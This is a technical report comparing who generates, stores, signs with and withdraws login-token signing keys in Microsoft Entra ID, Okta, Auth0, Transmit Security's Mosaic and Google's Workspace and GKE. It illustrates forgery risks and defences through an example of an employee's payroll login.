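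Semperis knew of no real attacks and rated the risk as moderate, or severe if the application is critical to the business. It reported its findings to Microsoft on 2 January 2024. Microsoft replied that the issue did not need an immediate fix, according to a news report reproduced by Vulners, a vulnerability database. That was reasonable, since Entra ID was working as designed. In an interview with Semperis, Woodruff also blamed the way businesses handle certificates rather than the identity providers.

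The case for importing a key is weak. Importing lets the customer make the key and sign with it, which the customer rarely needs to do. Microsoft no longer makes the key, but it can still sign with it. Unless an application has some unusual requirement, the certificate that Entra ID creates is safer.

### Policy keys in Azure AD B2C and External ID

Azure AD B2C gives customers more control over signing keys. It stores keys in containers called keysets, and a customer's login policy specifies which keyset signs its tokens. An administrator can upload a key pair or have B2C generate one, set the dates when each key starts and stops signing, and disable a key. According to Microsoft's documentation for its China cloud, the published key set changes with the contents of the keyset.

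A customer that lets B2C generate the key controls the schedule without creating a copy outside Microsoft. Microsoft describes the private keys as "known only to Azure AD B2C", but this is true of an uploaded key only if the customer destroys all its own copies.

Two details weaken the customer's power to withdraw a key. When an administrator deletes a keyset, B2C makes a copy with a name ending in ".bak", whereas the NIST draft requires an operator to destroy every copy of a withdrawn private key. Microsoft also suggests keeping a spare key with no start or end date so that logins continue if the others expire, but nobody is forced to replace that spare.

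In B2C, only customers who write custom login policies can use policy keys. Microsoft stopped selling B2C to new customers on 1 May 2025, and its successor is Microsoft Entra External ID. In May 2026 Microsoft released a mode of External ID for large customers moving from B2C. This mode keeps their existing user directory but limits some advanced customization. Microsoft's announcement does not mention policy keys, so a company that relies on them should confirm with Microsoft that the mode supports them before it moves.

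The table compares the options by the five powers.

| Signing key | Generates | Stores | Can sign | Can withdraw | Decides which keys count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global key | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Custom signing key | Customer | Microsoft, plus any copies the customer keeps | Microsoft and anyone with a copy | Customer can upload a replacement; Microsoft updates the key set | Microsoft, unless the application has a fixed key |
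| SAML certificate made by Entra ID | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Customer, in both Entra ID and the application | Application's administrator |
| Imported SAML certificate | Customer | Microsoft, plus any copies the customer keeps | Microsoft and anyone with a copy | Customer, in both Entra ID and the application | Application's administrator |
| B2C policy key | Microsoft or customer | Microsoft, plus any copies of an uploaded key | Microsoft and anyone with a copy | Customer can disable it | Customer chooses the keys; Microsoft publishes them |

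### No signing with the customer's own HSM

Microsoft can sign login tokens in every case listed in the table. A customer could limit this only if Entra ID had to get each signature from the customer's own hardware security module (HSM), and there is no sign that any release in 2026 allows that.

Microsoft sells an HSM service, Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, where customers control the keys and Microsoft's staff cannot read them. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Microsoft uses the same service for its own token signing keys. But a key in Managed HSM never leaves the hardware unencrypted, and customers have to upload the custom signing key to Entra ID as a file. Microsoft documents no way for Entra ID to call a customer's Managed HSM instead.

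In July 2026 Microsoft opened a preview of external key management, which lets a customer keep an encryption root key in its own HSM, outside Microsoft's data centres. The preview covers only data at rest, not Entra ID's token signing, and does not support every operation that Managed HSM does. When an Azure service needs to unlock stored data, it sends a request through Managed HSM to the customer's hardware. The customer can stop all such operations by disconnecting the hardware.

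Entra ID's new features have focused on areas other than signing keys. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced stronger identity checks for passkeys, more controls on temporary administrator rights and tools for managing AI agents. In April 2026, it had made configurable token lifetimes generally available, which let customers make tokens for sensitive applications expire sooner but do little against someone who has the signing key.

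The number of signatures would probably not be an obstacle for a single customer. If 20,000 employees each use five applications through an eight-hour day, and each application gets a new token every 75 minutes, the average default lifetime of an access token, the customer needs about 640,000 signatures a day. That is about 22 a second over the eight hours, which commercial HSMs can handle. Reliability is the harder problem. In the current preview, Microsoft makes customers responsible for keeping their HSMs available. If logins depended on a customer's HSM, a failure would stop every new login, including those of the administrators trying to repair it.

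### Administrators who can replace a key

A custom key also lets some of the customer's own staff sign a token as Ana. Anyone with the role of Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator can upload one. While payroll relies on the global key, these administrators can change many of its settings but cannot sign its tokens. Once payroll reads its own key set, they can make a new key pair, upload it and keep a copy to sign with. Payroll might accept the new key within minutes if it refreshes its key set on seeing an unfamiliar key, and otherwise at its next daily check.

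From then on the administrator can forge tokens on any computer. Entra ID signs genuine tokens with the new key too, so employees notice nothing. An outsider who takes over the administrator's account can do the same. A former employee who kept the original file can also forge tokens until someone replaces the key.

This is harder to do with SAML if staff install certificates by hand. After the certificate is changed in Entra ID, logins fail until the application's administrator installs the new one, because the application still accepts only what it accepted before. This manual step makes SAML certificates tedious to replace, but it also involves a second person if different people administer Entra ID and the application.

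Semperis advises companies to limit who owns applications in Entra ID and to watch for changes to SAML signing keys, especially when the old key is not close to expiring. The same advice suits custom signing keys. A customer can also download payroll's key set every few minutes from outside Entra ID and raise an alarm if an unexpected key appears. New applications have a lock that blocks changes to the service principal, and the administrator has to turn off this lock before uploading a key. Microsoft's instructions do not mention turning it back on, but a customer should consider doing so.

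These administrator roles can be dangerous even where no application has a custom key. Datadog Security Labs' *I Spy* (2025) describes how a program with either role, or with permission to change all applications, could take over the built-in service principal for Exchange Online and use its permissions to add a federated domain. Entra ID would then accept tokens signed by an outside identity system. The attacker could forge a SAML token for any user synchronized between the company's own directory and Entra ID, including administrators with full control of the tenant.

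## Okta and Auth0: separate keys for each customer, held by the provider

Okta gives each customer its own signing keys. When a customer opens a tenant (an "org" in Okta's terms), Okta generates an RSA key pair to sign SAML assertions and a symmetric key to encrypt the customer's stored data. The keys for OAuth and OpenID Connect tokens are also specific to each tenant, according to a security white paper by Okta (2022). Someone who stole one customer's keys could therefore impersonate only that customer's users, whereas Entra ID's default key is shared by many customers.

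Auth0, which Okta owns, mostly handles logins for companies' own customers, and it also gives each tenant a separate signing key. In both products the provider normally makes the key, stores it and signs with it, although one Auth0 feature lets companies sign tokens themselves.

### How Okta protects the keys

Okta stores each tenant's keys in a separate encrypted keystore, which opens only with that tenant's master key. It keeps the keystores and master keys in different databases. According to Okta's white paper, it encrypts each master key in three ways: with a hardware-backed key management service, with a second such service in case the first fails, and with a backup key that two employees must retrieve together.

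This hardware protects the master keys, but it probably doesn't sign login tokens. According to the white paper, Okta holds tenant keys in memory for a short time and never stores them on disk. This suggests that Okta's servers decrypt a signing key and sign tokens with it themselves, so an intruder who controlled one of those servers might be able to copy the key.

Writing for Okta, Rogers (2020) said in *SAML Certificate Security* that the company's encryption ensures that "no system or employee has access to the private keying material". This can't be literally true, because some system has to use the key to sign.

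Rogers also suggested that customers compare Okta's log of logins with the logins their applications record. If the payroll application opened a session for Ana but Okta has no matching login, someone may have forged her token. A customer can do this without the signing key, but only for applications that keep good logs, and the intruder may already have read Ana's records by the time the customer finds the mismatch.

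### Rotating and pinning Okta's token keys

Okta issues OAuth and OpenID Connect tokens through authorization servers. Each tenant has a built-in one, the org authorization server, which handles sign-on to applications and access to Okta's own APIs. Customers can also create custom authorization servers to issue tokens for their own APIs. Okta generates the signing keys for both kinds.

According to Okta's *Key rotation*, the company currently replaces keys four times a year, though it can change this schedule without notice and replace keys immediately in an emergency. It normally generates a new key a few weeks before using it, so that applications have time to download the matching verification key.

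On a custom server, a customer can list the keys, look up a single key and rotate them. These are the only key operations in Okta's *Class AuthorizationServerKeysApi* (2024), a reference page for its Java library, and none of them imports a key. Each key is marked ACTIVE, NEXT or EXPIRED. When the customer rotates the keys, the ACTIVE key expires and the NEXT key starts signing immediately.

One rotation might not be enough after a theft, because Okta makes the next key in advance and an intruder who copied the whole keystore could have that key too. A second rotation should bring in a key made after the theft. The library also has no operation for removing an expired key, and Okta's rotation guide doesn't say when the old verification key leaves the key set. The customer can stop Okta from signing with a key but depends on Okta to stop applications from accepting it.

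Customers can turn off automatic rotation on a custom server and rotate the keys by hand. Okta's *Rotate signing keys* recommends this only for customers who can't use automatic rotation, which it calls more secure.

If a single application can't download new keys, an administrator can "pin" it. Okta then generates a separate key for that application, which stays in use when the server's other keys change. Somebody has to remember to replace this key, or it will keep working after it should have been retired. Microsoft had the same problem with an old key in 2023, on a much larger scale.

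Customers have less control over the org authorization server. They can pin the key for an application's ID tokens, but they can't rotate the server's keys themselves. Okta also doesn't publish the verification keys for this server's access tokens. An application has to send an access token to Okta to check whether it is valid, so Okta alone decides which keys to accept. This could be safer than checking a signature locally if Okta looks up the token in a record of those it has issued, as Google does with its own credentials. Okta doesn't say in its guide whether it does this.

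### The keys that customers can bring to Okta

Okta does accept keys from customers and calls some of them "signing keys", but they do not sign the tokens that Okta issues. Okta's *Manage keys* describes three uses for them:

| Key the customer brings | Who has the private key | What the private key does |
|---|---|---|
| "Signing key" for an application | The application | Signs the application's own requests to Okta |
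| Encryption key for ID tokens | The application | Decrypts ID tokens |
| Encryption key for access tokens | The API that receives the tokens | Decrypts access tokens from a custom server |

Customers give Okta only the public key, by uploading it or publishing it at a web address. They can keep the private key to themselves, but holding it does not let them control who can log in.

When payroll exchanges a temporary code for Ana's token, it has to prove its own identity to Okta. It can do this by signing a short message with a private signing key, and Okta checks the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than a shared password because Okta doesn't hold the private key and so can't leak it. But this signature only identifies payroll to Okta, and payroll still relies on Okta's signature to identify Ana.

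The encryption options are in Early Access, a stage before general release. Encryption prevents others who obtain Ana's token from reading her details. It does little to stop a forger, who can sign a false token with Okta's stolen key and encrypt it with payroll's public key. If payroll publishes that key at a web address, the forger can download it.

The settings of a custom authorization server list both kinds of key. Here is a shortened version of Okta's example, with an invented web address:

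```
"jwksUri": "https://keys.customer.example",
"credentials": {
  "signing": {
    "kid": "mGCeIdK0...",
    "rotationMode": "AUTO",
    "lastRotated": "2025-07-18",
    "nextRotation": "2025-10-16" } }
```

The first line gives the location where Okta can find the customer's encryption key. The other lines describe Okta's own signing key, which Okta will replace after 90 days. Okta's *Authorization Server Public Keys* likewise describes the keys customers add to these servers as keys for encrypting tokens.

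Okta contradicts this in the 2022 white paper, where it tells customers they can import their "own keys for SAML assertions and OAuth token signatures". Okta's current guides show no way to import a private key for either purpose. Okta may have been loosely describing its procedure for SAML certificates, in which the customer uploads a certificate but no private key. A customer that needs to import a signing key should ask Okta to demonstrate the feature before buying.

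### SAML certificates from the customer's own authority

For SAML, Okta normally uses a separate signing certificate for each application. Customers can instead use one certificate for the whole tenant, which is easier to manage, but Okta warns that if that certificate were compromised, every application relying on it would be affected.

Some companies require their own certificate authority to issue every certificate. Okta has a procedure for this:

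1. Okta creates a key pair and a certificate signing request, a file that contains the public key and the company's details.
2. The company's certificate authority uses the request to issue a certificate.
3. An administrator uploads the certificate to Okta and assigns it to the application.
4. The administrator installs the certificate in the application. Users cannot log in between the assignment in step 3 and this step.

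Okta makes the private key in step 1, keeps it throughout, and signs with it. The certificate that the customer uploads contains only the public key, although Okta's description of the procedure as a way to upload certificates "to sign the assertion" might suggest that the customer supplies the signing key.

This is a better way to meet the company's rule than importing a private key into Entra ID, because staff never have a key file that an intruder could use for a "Silver SAML" attack.

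An administrator can also copy the certificate to other applications. Okta offers this for older setups but advises against it, because the applications would then share one private key.

### Auth0's signing key

In Auth0, one key pair signs almost everything a tenant sends to its applications. Auth0's *Signing Keys* lists ID tokens, access tokens, SAML assertions and assertions in WS-Fed, an older login standard. Someone who stole this key could forge tokens for any of that customer's applications that accept the key, but not for another customer's applications.

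Auth0 customers can rotate to a new signing key and revoke the old one. After a theft they need to do both, because applications still accept the old key until the customer revokes it. Revoking it too early can lock users out of applications that haven't yet picked up the new verification key. Auth0 advises customers to rotate keys regularly to prepare for an emergency, and to test the process on a development tenant first.

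### "Control Your Own Key" and "Bring Your Own Key"

Auth0 sells two features whose names suggest control over signing, but both manage encryption keys. Auth0's *Customer Managed Keys* describes a hierarchy in which each key encrypts the one below it:

```
Environment root key     in an HSM, shared by all tenants
        |                in the same Auth0 environment
Tenant master key        one for each customer
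        |
Namespace keys           separate keys for different purposes
        |
Data encryption keys     stored next to the data
        |
Stored secrets and data
```

With "Control Your Own Key", an administrator can tell Auth0 to replace the tenant master key and the namespace keys below it. Auth0 makes the new keys, encrypts the existing namespace keys with the new master key, and keeps them to read older data. The customer decides when to do this but never handles a key. Auth0 also rotates tenant encryption keys automatically once a year.

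"Bring Your Own Key" lets a customer replace the shared root key at the top with its own. Auth0 says this requires an Enterprise plan with the Highly Regulated Identity add-on. The customer asks Auth0 for a public wrapping key, generates a root key, encrypts it with the wrapping key and uploads the result. Auth0 imports the root key into its HSM and creates a new tenant master key under it. The customer is then responsible for rotating the root key.

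This is safer than Microsoft's procedure for uploading custom signing keys, in which the customer sends the key file and its password together. The customer can also generate the root key in its own HSM and keep a copy on its premises. But the working copy is in Auth0's HSM, and Auth0 uses it to unlock the customer's data in normal operation.

### What the root key does to signing

Auth0 doesn't mention token signing keys in its description of the hierarchy, but it says the hierarchy protects "customer secrets and data", which could include them. *Security Questions*, a thread on Auth0's community forum, describes tenant signing keys as encrypted with 256-bit AES and stored in databases separate from other data. This is consistent with the hierarchy but doesn't show that the signing keys are part of it, since many storage systems use the same type of encryption.

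Replacing the root key doesn't give the customer control of signing. If the signing key is outside the hierarchy, the replacement doesn't affect it. If it is inside, Auth0 changes the encryption that protects it but not the key itself. Either way, Payroll keeps using the same verification key to check Ana's tokens, so a stolen copy of the signing key would still work.

Deleting the root key doesn't stop Auth0 from signing either. According to Auth0's *Configure Customer Managed Keys with the Management API*, Auth0 then re-encrypts the hierarchy with its own root key, which "does not negatively impact existing data and authentication flows". This returns the customer to the default arrangement, and it requires Auth0 to be able to unlock the customer's keys during the deletion.

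The feature could still be useful to a bank that has to prove to a regulator where its encryption keys came from, or that doesn't want to share a root key with other companies. To stop someone from forging tokens, the bank should rotate and revoke the signing key instead.

### Customers who sign tokens themselves

Another Auth0 feature, Customer Provided Public Signing Keys, does involve signing. The customer keeps the private key, and Auth0 adds the matching verification key to the tenant's published key set. In July 2026 the feature was still in Early Access. It required an Enterprise plan, a custom web domain and Auth0's Private Cloud, according to Auth0's *Customer Provided Public Signing Keys*.

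Suppose Ana's employer uses this feature. Auth0 checks her password and code and issues an access token as usual. A proxy, a program the employer runs between Auth0 and the employer's applications, receives the token, makes any changes the applications need and signs the new version with the employer's key. Payroll's API downloads the key set from the employer's custom domain, finds the employer's verification key and accepts the token.

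The customer has to protect the private key, because Auth0 never receives it. The programming interface for this feature has fields only for public keys, and Auth0's sample request lists "verify" as the key's only permitted operation. One line in Auth0's guide doesn't fit this design, because it makes Auth0's key management system responsible for protecting "the signing keys you generate and provide".

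Under this arrangement, the customer generates its own key, stores it and signs with it. The customer can also tell Auth0 to remove the verification key from the published list. But Auth0's own keys remain in that list. If payroll accepts any key in the list, someone who steals Auth0's signing key can bypass the proxy and send a forged token straight to payroll.

The employer could prevent that by making payroll accept only tokens signed with the employer's key. But the thief could still send the forged token to the proxy. The proxy would find a valid Auth0 signature and re-sign the token with the employer's key, unless it also checked evidence of Ana's login that Auth0 could not have produced.

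An attacker with permission to change the custom keys can also forge tokens without stealing a key, by uploading their own verification key and signing with the matching private key. The upload replaces the customer's whole set of up to ten custom keys, so it might break existing logins and expose the intruder unless they include the existing keys. As with Entra ID's custom keys, customers should watch the published list for unfamiliar keys.

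Auth0 presents the feature mainly as a way to keep older systems working. A company might have thousands of devices in the field that already trust its key and are difficult to update. The proxy can give those devices tokens they accept. But Auth0's APIs reject tokens signed with customer keys, so the customer still needs tokens signed by Auth0 to call those APIs.

In June 2026 a customer writing as aktad asked Auth0 to accept customers' private signing keys, in a post titled *Support uploading customer-owned private keys (BYOK) into Auth0*. The customer explained that their company's applications could not verify tokens signed with Auth0's keys. An Auth0 representative replied that an item addressing this was in the backlog and suggested using the public key feature in the meantime.

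The request also mentioned rules that require customers to generate and control their own keys. Uploading a private key would solve the compatibility problem without a proxy, but it would give the customer less control than the existing feature does, because Auth0 could also sign with the key.

### Mosaic and the key that "never leaves your control"

Transmit Security, a competitor of Auth0, already lets customers upload private signing keys to its Mosaic platform. By default, Mosaic signs a tenant's tokens with a "Global signing key", which despite its name belongs to that tenant alone. A customer can instead give an application a separate key, which either Mosaic generates or the customer uploads.

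Customers who upload a signing key to Transmit Security's Mosaic give up exclusive control of the private key, although *Manage token signing keys* says that signing with an uploaded key relies on material that "never leaves your control". According to the instructions on the same page, the customer uploads "the key material" in Mosaic's administration portal and changes the key's status to "Signing", after which Mosaic signs all the application's new tokens with it. Mosaic could not sign with a public key, so it would need either a copy of the private key or a connection to a system where the customer keeps it, and the instructions include no such connection.

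The statement is true only in the sense that the customer decides when Mosaic uses the key. Transmit Security also recommends the feature to companies whose regulators require them to generate and store the private key themselves. An uploaded key may satisfy a rule that the customer must have a copy, but not a rule that nobody else may have one.

The customer does have good control over when keys change. It can publish a new verification key before Mosaic starts signing with the private key, leave the old key valid until existing tokens expire, and then disable it. Disabling a key removes it from the published set immediately, though applications that saved the old set may accept the key for longer. The instructions for setting up a first key leave out publishing it in advance, so if a customer follows them exactly, some applications may briefly reject new tokens.

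Customers also need to disable the Global key for the application once the old tokens have expired. Mosaic lets them keep the key valid during the changeover, but while it remains in the published set, someone who stole it could still forge tokens for the application.

The table compares who has each of the five powers in the arrangements from all three companies.

| Signing key | Generates | Stores | Can sign | Can withdraw | Decides which keys count |
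|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta org authorization server | Okta | Okta | Okta | Okta | Okta |
| Okta custom authorization server | Okta | Okta | Okta | Customer can rotate; Okta updates the key set | Okta, unless the application has a fixed key |
| Okta SAML certificate | Okta | Okta | Okta | Customer, in both Okta and the application | Application's administrator |
| Auth0 tenant key | Auth0 | Auth0 | Auth0 | Customer can revoke it | Auth0, unless the application has a fixed key |
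| Customer's own key, published by Auth0 | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer can have Auth0 remove it | Customer adds keys; Auth0 publishes them with its own |
| Key uploaded to Mosaic | Customer | Transmit Security, plus any copies the customer keeps | Transmit Security and anyone with a copy | Customer can disable it | Customer chooses the keys; Transmit Security publishes them |

A key that Mosaic generates is the better choice for most customers that want a separate key for each application. It gives the same separation and control over timing as an uploaded key, without another copy for the customer to lose. Uploading a key makes more sense for a company whose devices already trust a particular key, or one that wants to be able to change providers without updating every application. Such a company should replace the key soon after leaving Mosaic, because Transmit Security may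 still have a copy.

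## Google: provider keys for people, customer keys for Kubernetes workloads

Google makes and holds the keys that sign tokens for people. Customers can't supply their own, but they can decide when to change the certificates for their SAML applications. They have more control over tokens for programs that run on Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines. Google can sign those tokens with a key that the customer manages.

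### One key set for every Google account

An application that lets people sign in with a Google account receives an ID token, which Google's *OpenID Connect* describes as "digitally signed by Google". The issuer in every token is accounts.google.com. Applications check the token's signature against a single key set that Google publishes for all accounts, both personal and business.

If Ana's employer uses Google Workspace, Google's suite of business applications, her token also has a claim called "hd", which contains the employer's domain. Here is part of an invented example:

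```
{ "iss": "https://accounts.google.com",
  "sub": "20481377...",
  "hd":  "employer.example" }
```

Payroll has to check this claim to admit only the employer's staff. The check keeps out people with genuine tokens from other organizations, but someone with Google's signing key could write any domain into a forged token. In 2023, the intruders at Microsoft needed a faulty check to get from consumer accounts into business mail. But a thief with Google's key might get into payroll even if payroll made every check in Google's guide, because Google has no separate business key that payroll could require.

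The thief can get in only if payroll accepts tokens from a browser or a phone app instead of collecting them directly from Google. Google's record of the credentials it has issued doesn't normally protect outside applications. Google runs a service that checks ID tokens for these applications on request, but it recommends the service only for debugging and doesn't say whether the service checks that record.

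Customers cannot control when these keys change. Google's OpenID Connect guide says they change "only infrequently", while another Google guide calls them "regularly rotated". Neither guide gives a schedule.

### SAML certificates in Google Workspace

Workspace and Cloud Identity, which offers Google's login service without the office software, can also log people in to SAML applications. According to Google's *Maintain SAML certificates*, each customer account has one default certificate that it can use for all its SAML applications. Google generates the certificate, which lasts five years. A customer can have at most two certificates at a time.

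Workspace super administrators can create, delete and download these certificates, which applications use to check signatures. Google doesn't describe a way to export the private key or upload a different one, so a customer that wants to sign with its own key has to use an outside identity provider.

Google doesn't say that each customer has a separate private key, but the separate certificates suggest it. A customer's applications usually share a key, though, so anyone who stole it could impersonate Ana to all of them. Entra ID and Okta normally use a different certificate for each application. A Google customer could divide its applications between two certificates, but two is the limit, so it would have to move all the applications to one certificate before replacing the other.

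Until August 2017, customers needed help from Google's support staff to change a certificate, but administrators can now do it themselves (Google, 2017). They must also install the new certificate in each application, and Google warns that it may take up to 24 hours to become available.

Deleting a stolen certificate in Google's console doesn't stop a thief, because the applications still trust it. Administrators should remove the stolen certificate from the applications straight away, even if nobody can log in until the replacement works.

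### Tokens for programs in a cluster

Suppose Ana's employer runs its nightly payroll backup on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted Kubernetes. The machines that run the employer's programs form a cluster. Each program runs in a unit called a pod and acts under a service account, which is like a user account for software. To get the database password, the backup sends the cluster's API server a request with a token that identifies its service account.

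These tokens are JSON Web Tokens, like Ana's. Anyone who could forge them could send requests to the cluster as its most powerful service account.

Google runs the API server and the rest of the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that manages the cluster. By default, it also manages the key that signs the tokens. Google Cloud's *About GKE control plane authority* describes optional features that let customers instead use a key in Cloud KMS, Google's key management service. Google aims these features at regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. They are generally available, but only to "eligible" customers who request access through their account team, according to *Running a GKE cluster with control plane authority features*, an undated Google guide.

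The arrangement works as follows:

1. **Create the key.** The employer creates an RSA signing key in Cloud KMS, in the same region as the future cluster.
2. **Grant permission.** The employer allows the GKE service agent, the account through which Google's Kubernetes service acts for the customer, to use the key.
3. **Create the cluster.** The employer names the key twice in the cluster's settings, as the signing key and as the verification key. Customers can't add this feature to an existing cluster.
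4. **Sign.** When the backup starts, the API server writes a token for it. GKE sends a hash of the token to Cloud KMS, which returns a signature.
5. **Verify.** When the backup asks for the database password, the API server checks the token against the cluster's list of verification keys.

Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE* says that software-protected keys are sufficient for most uses, although its sample commands create the keys in an HSM. An HSM is better for a customer mainly worried about someone copying the key.

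The API server accepts certificates as well as tokens, so an intruder who can't forge a token for the backup might try to forge a certificate instead. A customer that takes over the token key should therefore also take over the keys that sign certificates. Google supports this through its certificate authority service.

Kubernetes normally keeps its token signing key in a file that the API server loads when it starts. Anyone with privileged access to the server's files can copy the key, and replacing it requires restarting the server. The Kubernetes design proposal *Support external signing of service account tokens* (2019) lets an outside service hold the key instead. The API server still writes the claims and assembles the token, so the outside service can't change which account the token is for. The feature became stable in Kubernetes version 1.36, and Google has connected GKE to it.

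### Replacing the key by hand

Cloud KMS can't replace this kind of key automatically. Google Cloud's *Rotate customer-managed control plane CAs and keys* gives a manual procedure for clusters running GKE version 1.35.2 or later:

1. Create a new version of the key and add it to the cluster's list of verification keys.
2. Wait up to 10 minutes. Then download the cluster's key set from both Google's API and the API server, to confirm that each contains the old and new keys.
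3. Tell the cluster to sign with the new key.
4. Wait for the old tokens to expire, which takes an hour by default and at most 24 hours.
5. Remove the old key from the verification list and disable it. Destroy it a few days later if the cluster is still working.

This order ensures that the API server accepts the new key before any program receives a token signed with it. Google advises customers to replace the key only if their organization requires it, since Cloud KMS keys don't expire and a change could disrupt running programs. But a customer that never practises the procedure will first try it in an emergency, so it would be safer to learn it on a test cluster.

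### Withdrawing the key in an emergency

After an intrusion, the customer has to stop new signatures and make the cluster reject tokens that the intruder has already collected.

The customer can stop new signatures by disabling the key. Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* says this normally takes up to a minute but can take several hours in exceptional cases. Those times are for encryption and decryption, but they presumably apply to signing too. If the customer can't wait, the document suggests removing permission to use the key, which it says takes effect within seconds. However, Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says permission changes typically take about two minutes, possibly longer. The customer should do both and then watch the KMS log for further signatures.

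Tokens signed earlier still work until they expire, unless the customer removes the key from the cluster's verification list. Google says an addition to this list can take 10 minutes to reach every server, and a removal may take as long. Removing the key also invalidates the backup's genuine token, so the customer needs a replacement key ready.

Without a replacement, new pods can't get tokens, and running pods lose access to the API server as their tokens expire. This can also happen by accident, because GKE doesn't prevent a customer from deleting a key that a cluster is using.

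### The KMS log as a record of signatures

Suppose the security team notices that the backup's service account read the database password at four in the afternoon, although the backup runs at night. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* explains how to trace the token through three logs. With invented values, the entries look like this:

```
Kubernetes API log    token ID:     7f3c...
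                      request:      read database password

GKE issuance log      token ID:     7f3c...
                      hash to sign: 9a41...

Cloud KMS log         hash signed:  9a41...
                      key:          sa-signing-key, version 1
```

The token ID connects the request to the moment GKE issued the token, and the hash connects that token to a signature in Cloud KMS.

Google's procedure starts with a suspicious request and works backwards. A customer looking for forged tokens should also start from the KMS log and check that every signature has a matching entry in the issuance log. If an intruder had called Cloud KMS directly to sign an invented token, that signature would have no match. Starting from the request could miss this forgery, because the intruder can copy the ID of a genuine token into the forged one. The request would then seem to lead back to a token that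 GKE issued.

Google notes that the KMS log doesn't distinguish between tokens and certificates. But the log does identify the key, so a customer that uses separate keys for the two, as in Google's instructions, can tell them apart.

The KMS log is independent of the cluster, but Google runs both. An intruder who took over Google's signing software for GKE might be able to request a false token through the normal route. The issuance log would then contain an entry for that token, and all three logs would be consistent. To detect the false token, the customer would need its own evidence of which programs were running, such as the backup's schedule.

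Customers have to turn on the KMS log of signatures themselves, and should do so before creating the cluster. Otherwise they could have no record of the earliest signatures, much as the US Commerce Department in 2023 had no record of the days before its log was turned on. GKE logs issued tokens automatically and keeps those entries for 400 days, but the KMS log may not be kept as long, so customers should check its retention period.

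### How much control the customer has

The table compares Google's arrangements by the five powers.

| Signing key | Generates | Stores | Can sign | Can withdraw | Decides which keys count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google account ID tokens | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Workspace SAML certificate | Google | Google | Google | Customer, in both Workspace and the application | Application's administrator |
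| GKE default key | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| GKE key in Cloud KMS | Cloud KMS, at the customer's request | Google, in Cloud KMS | Google while the customer permits it, and anyone else the customer authorizes | Customer | Customer chooses the keys; Google runs the server that checks them |

The customer mainly gains control over withdrawing keys and deciding which ones the cluster trusts. Microsoft, Okta and Auth0 publish the key sets for tokens like Ana's, so their customers usually depend on them to remove a key. A GKE customer can edit the cluster's list of trusted keys directly.

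Google also suggests using these features to comply with rules that "mandate exclusive control over keys". But the customer's control isn't exclusive, because Google stores the key and its Kubernetes service can request signatures as long as it has permission, which it needs for the cluster to issue tokens.

Google also runs the API server that accepts the tokens. Someone who controlled that server could make it skip the signature check, so they wouldn't need to forge a token. Customers can see some of what Google's staff do there through Access Transparency, a log of staff connections and actions that Google itself writes.

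The customer's own staff can also misuse the key, because anyone with permission to sign with it can forge a token for any service account in the cluster. Google recommends keeping keys and clusters in separate projects (separately administered areas of a customer's cloud account) so that different teams manage them.

The key signs tokens for the cluster's API server. Google doesn't say that the key also signs the tokens that Cloud Storage or other Google Cloud services accept. If the backup saves its files in Cloud Storage, the employer should assume that access to them still depends on tokens signed with Google's own keys.

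### Imported and external keys

Google doesn't say whether customers can sign GKE tokens with a key they import or one they keep outside Google. Its instructions mention only software and HSM keys. According to Google Cloud's *Class UserManagedKeysConfig (2.52.0)*, the relevant setting accepts the address of any Cloud KMS key version. Customers can import signing keys into Cloud KMS, so an imported key might work, but it would have the same drawbacks as a key uploaded to Entra ID.

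An external key would change more, because the private key would stay in a system that the customer controls. Cloud KMS can sign with external keys, according to Google Cloud's list of key types. Google Cloud's *Encrypt etcd and control plane boot disks* rules out external keys for disk encryption, a related GKE feature, but the instructions for token signing contain no such ban. A customer that needs an external key should get Google's written confirmation that the setup is supported and test it before relying on it.

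Google's service could still request signatures as long as the customer allowed it, but the customer would have a signature log on its own equipment and could cut off signing without Google's help.

### Why Google offers this for programs and not for people

Google hasn't explained why it lets customers manage keys for Kubernetes tokens but not for people's logins. The main reason is probably the number of applications that accept its OpenID Connect logins. A cluster's tokens mostly go to one API server, which Google runs and can easily give a new list of keys. For logins, Google tells the developers of every application to build in the same address for finding its keys. If Ana's employer had its own key, each of those applications would have to be changed to accept that key for the employer's accounts and reject it for all others. Microsoft's mail system failed at a simpler version of this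 check in 2023.

That reason doesn't apply to SAML. Each SAML application already trusts a certificate that an administrator installed for that customer. Google could sign Workspace's SAML assertions with a customer's key in Cloud KMS, and the applications would need only a new certificate.

Signing volume doesn't rule it out either. Google Cloud's *Quotas* sets default limits on how much work a customer's keys can do, which come to roughly the following numbers of signatures:

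| Key | Signatures per minute |
|---|---|
| HSM, 4096-bit RSA | 214 |
| HSM, 3072-bit RSA | 857 |
| HSM, 2048-bit RSA | 2,000 |
| Software | 60,000 |
| External | 6,000 |

A cluster of 5,000 pods that each needed a new token every hour would use about 83 signatures a minute, so even the slowest type of key would be enough. The company considered earlier, with 20,000 employees who each need a new token for each of five applications every 75 minutes, would average about 1,330 signatures a minute over a working day. If everyone logged in to all five applications within the same 15 minutes, the company would need almost 6,700 a minute. That exceeds every default HSM limit, but a software key could handle it. Google can let customers exceed the HSM limits when it has spare capacity, but it strictly enforces the limit on external keys.

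Availability is a stronger objection. The Kubernetes proposal warns that an outside signing service "can easily cause an outage", even though calling it adds only about a millisecond to the time the service takes to sign. The proposal considers giving the API server a short-lived certificate so that it could keep signing during an outage, but leaves this for possible future work because the outside service would no longer record every token.

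If the backup's cluster loses its signing key, an administrator can still log in with a Google account and repair it. If someone mistakenly disabled a key that a whole company's logins depended on, the administrators might be locked out too. Google could reduce this risk by keeping an emergency login with a separate key, but an intruder who stole that key could then log in as an administrator.

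## Running your own identity server: AD FS, SolarWinds and Keycloak

An organization that runs its own identity server has all five powers over the signing key. If Ana's employer did this, and payroll accepted only tokens from the employer's server, a thief who stole a signing key from Microsoft, Okta or Google could not use it to forge a login to payroll. But the employer would have to defend its own key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that a cloud provider often secures the underlying machines, signs the tokens and keeps the infrastructure logs. An employer that hosts its own server has to do all of this and configure the service too.

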